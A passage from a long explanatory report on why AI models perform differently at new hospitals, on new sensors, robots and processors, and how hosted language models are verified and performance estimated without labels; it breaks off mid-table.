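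Some of the spread in the lower rows is probably noise from small samples. Even with 500 patients per hospital, chance alone moves a figure by a few points, and hChestXR's sensitivity for consolidation in Istanbul came from only 14 patients. The Mia study also left out cases that the software would not process in practice, which tends to raise any tool's measured performance.

A hospital that has only a vendor's figure might reasonably plan for sensitivity five to ten points lower at the default threshold, and should be prepared for a 20-point drop, which has happened with products already on sale. The smaller drop is more likely when the task is narrow, the scanner is familiar and the patients are similar, though RBfracture met all three conditions and still did badly on hands at one hospital.

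### Shortcuts

A model can score well by using clues that have nothing to do with the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. The standard example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network.

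About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network that could tell the two sources apart could therefore predict pneumonia well without using any signs of disease in the lungs. On the pooled images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on that pool reached 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana, where the source did not help predict pneumonia.

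The networks did significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. They could also recognize which hospital an X-ray came from with "extremely high accuracy", according to Radiology Business' *Why AI models must always be tested on data from outside*. Hospitals leave many traces on an X-ray, such as metal markers that show left and right, text in a corner, or the machine's image processing. Portable machines are another clue because staff use them for patients who are too ill to move.

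Adding more hospitals to the training data does not always help. If the disease is much more common at some hospitals than at others, the model can use traces of where an image came from as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and each new hospital gives it another shortcut. An internal test cannot detect this problem because the test images carry the same traces as the training images, so the shortcut still works.

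### Scanner settings and tissue stains

CT scanners measure the density of each point in the body in Hounsfield units, a standard scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. But the images still vary with the scanner's settings. One setting is the reconstruction kernel, the filter that turns raw measurements into a picture. A sharp kernel brings out both edges and noise, while a smooth one suppresses both. Thicker slices blur small objects into their surroundings, and lower radiation doses add noise. A nodule a few millimetres wide covers only a few pixels, so a model trained on smooth images may miss it in a noisy one, or mistake noise for a nodule.

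Khan, Noor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 studies in *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*. They cite accuracy losses of 10% to 20% on unfamiliar scanners, kernels or doses, a range they took from earlier literature because the studies varied too much for them to calculate their own average. Methods that match kernels or standardize Hounsfield values kept the loss below 8% in several studies. Contrast enhancement, which makes nodules easier to see, raised sensitivity by 10% to 15% but often distorted the Hounsfield values.

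A hospital controls some of these settings. In the Bulgarian stroke study, staff sent BrainScan only one series of images from each scan, with slices 5 mm thick, and the main scanner settings stayed the same all year. This consistency makes a hospital's results easier to interpret, but the results may not apply to a nearby hospital that uses thinner slices.

Pathology has a similar problem with colour. Laboratories stain tissue before they examine it, and the shade depends on the dyes, the timing and the slide scanner. Many new pathology tools start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from huge numbers of slides and that other developers adapt to particular tasks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical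 centre a slide came from, despite their large training sets.

The researchers checked which images each model represented as most similar to a given tumour image. They divided the number of these neighbours that showed the same kind of tissue by the number that came from the same centre, so a score above 1 means the model groups images more by biology than by laboratory. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, and only slightly. A tool built on a model that groups images mainly by laboratory can learn the kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues described, even if the tool's own developer was careful.

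### Poor images in the field

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes, had matched specialists on stored photographs before it went to clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes observations of nurses using it at 11 of those clinics. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and slow internet connections delayed the results. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye.

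The algorithm's accuracy was not the main problem, and later results support this. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) tested the system prospectively on more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, with a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists reading the same images detected 84.8%, with almost the same specificity.

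Brant and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked about 1% of the patients whom the system had screened at 45 sites over more than four years. Sensitivity for the most severe forms of the disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. These results suggest that an algorithm can perform well in clinics far from where it was trained, but a buyer would also need to know how many photographs it rejects.

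### A different mix of patients

An AI tool's sensitivity can differ between hospitals with identical software and scanners, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others and hospitals see them in different proportions. In the 2025 meta-analysis of brain bleeds, commercial tools found 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 83.5% of subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull. At those rates, a tool would find 92.5% of all bleeds at a hospital where 80% are within the brain tissue and 20% are subdural. At a hospital with the opposite mix, perhaps one that treats many older people after falls, it would find 85.8%.

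In an early American evaluation at the University of Wisconsin, Aidoc's tool had lower sensitivity than in previous studies and did worse on patients who had had brain surgery, according to Health Imaging's *Algorithm’s ‘unexpected’ weakness raises larger concerns about AI’s potential in broader populations*. A hospital with a large neurosurgery department would see more of these patients than a small general hospital.

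The best-known failure of this kind involved a non-imaging model that Epic, a company whose electronic records many US hospitals use, supplied to them. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the threshold the hospital used, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

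*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in a single US network. The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 and tended to be lower where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. This suggests that the model was less able to identify sepsis among people who were already very sick. A result from one hospital therefore doesn't reliably predict performance at another, even within the same network.

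Besides patient mix, another fault was that the original model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order improves the model's score without giving the doctor new information. It also makes the model depend on local prescribing habits. In 2022 the news site STAT reported, in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, that the company's new version relied less on such orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. That advice implies that a single model will not fit every hospital. It also makes Epic's own accuracy figures less useful to a buyer, since each hospital ends up with a slightly different model.

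### Separating one cause from another

Few of these studies can show why performance changed, because patients, machines, staff and labels usually all differ between hospitals. In the Mia study, every IMS Giotto machine was in Hungary. The researchers attributed Mia's higher specificity there to region, but their data could not rule out the machine as the cause.

The same design is better at showing that performance holds. If patients and machines both change and the results stay the same, probably neither matters much for that product, unless the two effects cancel out. The stable results from three British centres with three makes of machine are therefore some evidence that performance holds. They do not extend to a fourth make, as another product's results on Philips images in the Swiss screening programme showed.

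Other studies change fewer things at once. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products for detecting brain bleeds on the same 4,027 consecutive scans from one Swedish hospital. Because the patients, scanners and labels were the same, any real difference must come from the products. Riveira-Martin and colleagues tested one product on two makes of machine at one centre. The women imaged on each machine may also have differed, and ruling that out would require imaging the same women on both, which would expose them to extra radiation for no medical benefit.

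Publication bias also distorts the record, and Yu and colleagues list it as a possible problem in their own review. It can make AI tools look better or worse than they are. A vendor has little reason to publish a poor result, and several of the Mia study's authors worked for the company that made Mia. A hospital that buys a tool and finds it works as advertised may not think the result worth publishing, while a surprising failure makes a good paper. The Bulgarian researchers who tested BrainScan had no ties to its maker, and they published both its weak result on strokes and its strong one on bleeds. Reports like theirs are the most useful to a hospital considering the same product, especially if they come from a place with similar patients and the same scanner.

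## Moving a model to different sensors, machines and processors

Hospitals can rarely test a model on a different scanner without also changing the patients. Engineers outside medicine can drive the same car past four different lidars, or run the same language model on two kinds of chip, so they can come closer to measuring the effect of the hardware alone.

### A sensor problem that was mostly car size

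A lidar sends out beams at fixed vertical angles, and a detection model uses the points they hit to draw boxes around cars and pedestrians. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on data from around Karlsruhe and tested it on data Waymo recorded in three American cities. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cars and false detections. On nearby, unobstructed cars, the detector scored 11.9, while the same kind of detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3.

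The detector found most of the American cars but drew boxes the size of German cars around them, which suggests that the misses came more from car size than from the difference in lidars. A detection counted only if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the volume they covered together. A predicted box that sits entirely inside the true one but is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low has an overlap of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, and so counts as a miss.

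| Change to the German-trained detector | Score on Waymo's cars |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Add the average size difference to every box | 16.2 |
| Fine-tune on German scenes with the cars enlarged to the American average | 53.3 |
| Fine-tune on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Give every detected car its true size | 77.1 |
| Train on Waymo's data instead | 85.3 |

Enlarging the German cars needs no labels from the new country, only average car sizes, which a vehicle registration office could supply. Adding the same size difference directly to the detector's boxes worked badly. The detector had already stretched them a little for the larger cars, so the correction overshot. On another American dataset, it cut the score from 27.7 to 9.0.

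For this pair of datasets, using true sizes closes all but about 8 points of the 73-point gap, so the difference in lidar can explain little of it. Sensors mattered more elsewhere in the study, mainly the ones used to collect the test data. When the researchers scored boxes from above, a detector trained on sparse 32-beam data got 73.4 on its own dataset and 89.0 on a denser one.

### The same country with different lidars

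*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares data from a robotaxi and a self-driving bus, both recorded in Japan and labelled by the same rules, so differences between countries don't affect the comparison. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on its roof and smaller ones around it. A single roof lidar would leave large blind spots along the sides and rear of a bus, so the bus carries its lidars at the front, rear and front corners.

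A model trained on data from the taxi scored 53.1 on data from the bus, while one trained on the bus data scored 62.0. This benchmark matches predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres, so a box of the wrong size can still count as a match. The 9-point loss is therefore not comparable with the 73-point loss that Wang and colleagues found.

Nearly all of the drop in scores was in a few classes. On the bus data, the taxi model scored 72.0 for cars and 65.0 for pedestrians, compared with 75.0 and 63.9 for a model trained on data from both vehicles. For the bus class, it scored 36.4, compared with 86.6. The sensors probably don't explain all of that gap, since the taxi model scored only 49.7 for the bus class on the taxi data.

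Fine-tuning on a tenth of the labelled bus data, roughly a thousand frames, raised the overall score to 61.8. Fine-tuning instead on labels that a larger model had generated, without human checking, lowered the score slightly, to 52.0. Those labels were poor for small objects, and the score for pedestrians dropped by more than six points. A fleet operator who moves a detector to a new vehicle should therefore budget for some human labelling.

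### Why the number of beams misleads

A lidar beam helps only if it hits the target, but buyers compare lidars by beam count. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four lidars by mounting each in turn on the same roadside bracket and driving the same vehicles past. A car returned enough points for a reliable label only up to about 20 metres from the 16-beam unit, but beyond 80 metres from the 128-beam unit.

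The 80-beam unit did as well as the 128-beam one. Both point 77 beams below the horizon at almost identical angles, and nearly all the 128-beam unit's extra beams point above it. Beam spacing also matters. The 80-beam unit concentrates its beams on the road and puts 43 of them on a car at 20 metres. If its beams were evenly spaced over the same field of view, only 14 would hit the car.

Mounting a lidar higher enlarges the blind circle around it. If the lowest beam points down at an angle θ and the lidar stands h metres above the ground, the circle has a radius of h / tan θ. For the 128-beam unit, that is 3.2 metres at a height of 1.5 metres and 5.4 metres at 2.5 metres. But the higher position shortened the hidden strip behind a car from 10.0 to 4.6 metres. Daylight made almost no difference to the number of points.

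These results come from fixed sensors beside one campus road, but the geometry applies to any vehicle. Before buying a lidar, an engineer can use the beam angles on its data sheet to work out how many beams would hit a cyclist at the vehicle's stopping distance. A bicycle at 20 metres returned about as many points as a car at 40, so a test that uses only cars will overstate the performance of a sparse lidar.

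A simulator can change the sensor's position while everything else stays the same. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) included a contest of this kind. According to *GBlobs* (2025), which describes one entry, competitors trained on simulated data from four known lidar placements, and the organizers kept the test placements secret so that nobody could tune a detector to them.

### Camera lenses and image processing

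A model that estimates distance from a single camera depends on the focal length of the lens. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is 50 pixels tall in the image. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, it is 60 pixels tall. A model that still uses the old focal length will place the car at 25 metres, and a vehicle would brake too early. With a shorter focal length, the model would overestimate the distance and the vehicle would brake too late, which is more dangerous. Some models take the focal length as an input, which removes this error if the value is correct.

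Cameras also process the picture before any model receives it. They reduce noise, adjust colour, sharpen edges and compress the file, and each manufacturer does this differently. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2021) compared how an image classifier labelled nearly identical pictures from different phones. For 14% to 17% of the images, the classification differed for at least one phone. Image processing and compression formats accounted for much of the disagreement.

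Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect whether a model's answers change between phones, because errors on one phone's pictures can offset errors on the other's. A model could be right on 80% of the pictures from each of two phones and still give different answers for as many as 40% of the scenes. A better test is to photograph the same scenes with both phones and count the scenes where the model is right on only one of the two pictures.

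### Controllers on a different machine

Unlike a detector's mistakes, a controller's mistakes affect its later inputs, because its commands change what its sensors measure next. The controller has also learned how quickly one machine's motors react, how much its joints resist and how long a command takes to arrive. On a second unit with worn gears, the same command produces less movement. A heating controller has the same problem in a building with thick concrete walls, which keep releasing heat for hours after the valve closes, or in a climate colder than any in its training data.

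For simple controllers, engineers can calculate in advance how much change is safe. Suppose a controller moves a robot's joint at a speed of k times the remaining error, and its commands take effect after τ seconds. The joint settles if kτ is less than π/2, about 1.57, and swings ever more widely if kτ is greater. With k = 5 per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, kτ is 0.5, so the joint stays stable if the delay triples or if a stronger motor triples the response. Each of these stability margins holds only if nothing else changes. If the delay and the response both double, kτ reaches 2 and the joint becomes unstable.

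The guarantee also depends on how accurately the equations describe the machine, and it covers only stability, not good performance. Even a controller that is mathematically optimal for those equations may tolerate almost no error in them. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that one standard optimal design has no guaranteed margin for such errors.

A neural network that controls a robot usually has no such formula, so its developers train it under varied conditions. In domain randomization, they list the properties that might differ on the real machine, such as friction, mass, motor strength, delay and sensor noise, and choose a range for each. The simulator draws new values from those ranges at the start of every practice run. The network is not given these values, so training favours behaviour that works across most of them. The developers then run the network on the real machine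 without further training.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) used this method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target. On the real arm, the best policy succeeded in 89% of trials, while one trained without randomization failed every time. Unlike a stability margin, the method does not make its limits explicit. Training rewards average performance over all the draws, so a policy can still fail for some combinations of values within the ranges, and training gives no reason to expect it to work outside them. Very wide ranges tend to make the policy slow and cautious in all conditions.

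Online adaptation reduces that drawback by having the robot estimate the conditions it is in. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) first trained a walking policy that received the simulator's true friction, load and motor strength, compressed into eight numbers. They then trained a second network to estimate those numbers from the robot's recent movements and commands. A real robot has no access to the true values, so it relies on the second network. When a foot slips, the movement no longer matches the command, so the network's estimate changes and the policy adjusts the gait. The robot never fell in trials on sand, mud and tall grass, and it descended a set of outdoor steps in 70% of attempts, though its training had included no stairs.

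The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A policy trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. This shows that a laboratory with little data can benefit from data collected by others. It does not show that a policy can control a kind of robot it was not trained on, because the pool included data from the laboratories' own robots.

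In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on household chores in homes that were not in the training data. The model performed better as the number of training homes increased. With about 100 training homes, it did nearly as well as a version also trained on data from the test homes.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% for building cooling at two sites. Each site had its own controller, so a property company could expect the method, but not the trained controller, to carry over to other buildings.

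Someone who receives a learned controller can measure a rough stability margin on the new machine. Under safe conditions, they add delay in software until the task fails, separately scale the commands up or down until it fails, and then test both changes together. If small changes make the task fail, ordinary wear may be enough to cause failure.

### Identical weights, different answers

Language models often behave differently on different processors even when the software is identical, because processors round after each addition and the result can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078.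 If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

Different chips split up long sums differently, and so does a single chip when its batch size (the number of requests it handles at once) changes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) identifies updates to drivers and software libraries as further causes of varying answers.

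The differences are tiny, but they can change a language model's answer because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects the later ones. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" was about six percentage points more likely than "have" on one set-up and a hundredth of a point less likely on another. The model always picked the more likely token, so the two answers differed from that point on.

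The researchers ran four models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a 500-problem test, the same model's score varied by about one point. Rounding does not obviously favour wrong answers, and its effects mostly average out over a longer test. A buyer who compares two chips on 30 questions could easily mistake the effect of rounding for a difference in quality.

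Exact agreement is possible but has drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and do all the arithmetic in 32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that another method, which makes results independent of batch size, slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and still gives different results on different GPU designs. The paper's own system restricts the processor to a standard arithmetic operation that gives the same bits on every design.

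### Compression to fewer bits

Companies that host open models often compress the weights to eight or four bits to save memory. Compression alters the model itself, so a longer test will not average out the effect. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The six 8-bit versions scored 5.5 points lower than the thirteen 16-bit ones on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 9 points lower on a 2025 competition. Quick general-knowledge tests showed no gap.

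These figures are rough. The paper gives the largest difference between any two hosts on the competition as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, and the hosts also used different chips and software. Even so, a test of compression should include long chains of reasoning, where a small error can grow.

### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company fell short of that aim in August and September 2025.

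A wrong setting on some TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Separately, some TPU operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. When they removed it while rewriting the code in August, they exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour.

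A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. If a fault ruins 0.8% of answers, a model that normally gets 90% of 500 questions right loses about 0.7 points, while chance typically moves such a score by 1.3 points. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the bad conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also replaced the approximate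 search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

The developer of an open model does not control all the servers that run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began testing other hosts after users complained about tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service. It uses two measures. The first, F1, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, treating the official service's decisions about when to call a tool as correct. The second is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The table shows some results for one Kimi K2 model in November 2025.

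| Host | F1 for when to call a tool | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, repeated runs | 84% on average | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

The first row shows that repeated runs of the official service agree only 84% of the time, because the model picks tokens partly at random. Moonshot therefore accepts any host above 80%. A host that is reliable on one model may be less reliable on another. DeepInfra's calls were all valid for this model, but only 87% were valid for a newer one.

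Such gaps can come from the serving software rather than from chips or compression. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a model that produced 1,286 valid tool calls on its official service but only 218 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM had left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, garbled empty messages, and rejected some calls because of the format of an ID. Fixing these faults raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors occurred because vLLM lacked the official service's component for blocking calls to tools the user has not offered.

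Wrong settings were another common cause, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a successor to the verifier. The new version checks a host's settings before it measures anything else. It also tests very long answers, to catch compression damage that doesn't show up in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

### Testing whether two hosts serve the same model

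Moonshot's method needs a task with checkable answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for language models that uses only text from each host. It checks whether both sets of text could have come from the same distribution.

The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The next step is to measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If the host serves the same model, an answer from the host should resemble a trusted answer as closely as two trusted answers resemble each other. The test statistic is:

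D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the host's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the host 60%. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two of the host's match with probability 0.52, and a trusted answer matches one of the host's with probability 0.56. D is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the host also answered "yes" 80% of the time, D would be 0.

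Real samples rarely give a D of exactly 0, so the tester needs to know how large D can get by chance. The tester can estimate this by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating D each time. If the real D exceeds 99% of the shuffled values, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, accepting either format as genuine. Eleven failed, and some differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though according to the paper no provider knew of the work before its release.

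A host can fail the test without swapping the model, because the text also changes when the host adjusts how random the answers are, discourages repetition or adds hidden instructions. *KBF* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 34 pairs of services running the same model differed more in their output than different models do.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, describes a test meant to allow for this. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers is under that model. A host's settings tend to make all its answers a little more or less surprising, so the tester adjusts one randomness parameter until the average surprise is zero. The tester then counts the answers that still deviate by more than three standard deviations and compares that count with the number honest settings produce.

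With 200 requests, costing less than 16 US cents, API-TAIL wrongly flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. When a host secretly answered one request in ten with another model, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the trials with short answers, TokenRhythm's adapted version of Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test detected no substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the host's answers among about 100 from a local copy of the model, and this method detected none either. TokenRhythm was comparing its own product with adapted rivals, so the results may overstate API-TAIL's advantage. Under ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected a host that substituted one deployment of the previous Qwen model for the current one.

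All these methods need a trusted copy of the model, which customers of a closed model do not have. They can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this with few tokens by looking for prompts where even a tiny change to the model greatly changes the answers.

Differences in text also don't reliably predict differences in quality. Across the Llama services, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two services' scores on a programming test. A customer whose host fails the text comparison knows that the published scores may no longer apply, but still has to measure accuracy on their own task.

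## Estimating performance at a new site without labels

A hospital that installs a new tool has thousands of scans within weeks but may wait years for the correct diagnoses. For the invented scan reader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, each label required a biopsy or two years of follow-up. Several methods estimate a model's performance from the new scans and the model's outputs, without new labels. Each depends on an assumption about what has changed, and the hospital usually can't check that assumption from unlabelled data alone.

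*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can determine accuracy at a new site from unlabeled data without an assumption about how that site differs from the original. Accuracy at the new site T depends on both the distribution of inputs, p_T(x), and the probability of each true answer for a given input, p_T(y|x). Knowing all of p_T(x) and the whole joint distribution p_S(x, y) at the original site S does not restrict p_T(y|x). Accuracy has a single possible value only if an assumption about the shift narrows p_T(y|x) down to one possibility.

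### One flag rate, several explanations

At the hospitals behind its performance claim, where 2% of people had the disease, the invented tool flagged 6.7% of scans. Suppose it flags 12% at a new hospital. If only prevalence has changed, the new prevalence is

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%

and 62% of the flags are right. But prevalence may still be 2%, and a new scanner may have raised the number of false alarms. Specificity would then be 89.6%, and only 15% of the flags would be right.

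Both explanations produce 1,200 flags among 10,000 people, but 741 of those flags are correct under the first explanation and 180 under the second. Scanning more people would make the 12% flag rate more precise but wouldn't help show which explanation is right. Performance could also be worse than either explanation implies. If the scanner had also cut sensitivity to 50%, a specificity of 88.8% would produce the same flag rate, and 8% of the flags would be correct.

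The tool's scores contain more information than its flags, but even the full distribution of inputs may not be enough to determine its error rate at the new site. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the inputs from each of two classes form a bell curve, and the curves overlap. At the new site, one curve makes up a larger share of the mixture. A prevalence shift could produce exactly this mixture, and so could a covariate shift, in which the probability of each class given the input stays the same. The two explanations imply different error rates for every classifier, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both cases from the inputs alone.

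### Importance weighting

If the shift is a covariate shift, old labelled cases can stand in for new ones once they have the right weights. The weight of a case with input x is

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

and the estimated accuracy is the weighted share of old cases that the model got right. If people over 65 made up 20% of the original test and make up 40% of the new site's patients, each of them counts double and everyone else counts 0.75 times.

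p(x) is hard to estimate for something as complicated as a scan, so one common version of importance weighting groups cases by the model's score. Each group's weight is its share of cases at the new site divided by its share in the labelled data. With only two groups, flagged and unflagged, the invented tool's weights are 0.12/0.067 = 1.79 and 0.88/0.933 = 0.94. Right and wrong flags get the same weight, so the estimated share of flags that are right stays at 27%, as at the original hospitals. This third answer from the same 12% is correct only if a flag is as likely to be right at the new site as it was before.

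Large weights also make the estimate noisy. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 1% of 10,000 labelled cases are people over 80, who make up half of the new site's patients. Weighting the cases to match the new site gives each of those 100 people a weight of 50 and everyone else about 0.5, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 400 equally weighted cases. If the labelled data include nobody over 80, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

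### Correcting for a change in prevalence

The calculation that gave 8.2% is the simplest case of label-shift correction. It is valid if people with the disease produce the same range of scans as before, and so do people without it. With several classes, the starting point is the confusion matrix M from labelled data, whose entry M_ij is the share of true class j that the model assigns to class i. If q lists the shares of each prediction at the new site, the new class shares p solve

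M p = q

and each old case of class y then gets the weight p_T(y)/p_S(y).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the two-class version to language models that grade other models' answers. In its simulation, the true share of correct answers was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout because the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers were each the same in both sets.

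Small errors in the matrix matter most when the disease is rare. At the original flag rate of 6.7%, a specificity of 95% implies a prevalence of 2%. If the true specificity were 94%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 0.8%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the assumption is false. For example, a flag rate of 4% would imply a negative prevalence, which is impossible. A second, higher threshold gives another check. Suppose the invented tool has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity at that threshold. If only prevalence has changed, rising to 8.2%, the tool should flag 5.9% of people at the new site. A rate of 3% would rule out that explanation, but a rate of 5.9% would not prove it, since other shifts can produce the same scores.

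### Stating what differs between two sites

In 2011 Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced transportability, a way to write down such assumptions and work out what follows from them. Their diagrams show causes as arrows, for example from age to disease, and from both disease and scanner to the image. A square points to each variable that may arise differently at the two sites. Mathematical rules then determine whether the new site's result follows from the old results plus data the new site can collect.

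If the only square points to a background variable z, such as age group, the formula is a weighted average:

performance at T = Σ_z (performance at S for group z) × p_T(z)

The earlier estimate of how a tool would perform at hospitals with different mixes of brain bleeds used this formula, with the type of bleed as z. For the invented tool, suppose specificity is 97% for people under 60 and 93% for people 60 and over. Overall specificity would be the claimed 95% at a site with equal numbers of each, and 93.8% at a site where 80% are in the older group. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the tool would flag only 8.7% of people even at a site where everyone was in the older group. A different age mix therefore can't explain a flag rate of 12%, so the diagram needs another square.

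If a square points to the image because the scanner is new, the formula requires information about how the new machine shows the same anatomy differently from the old one. Scans of other patients don't supply that. People who know both sites have to place the squares, and if they leave one out, the formula gives a wrong answer without any warning.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures how a wrong assumption about the cause of a data shift affects performance estimates. Its example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault records zero activity for people who still listen. The paper simulates both causes and compares importance weighting with optimal transport,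 which pairs each new case with a labelled old one and uses the old label. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What actually changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
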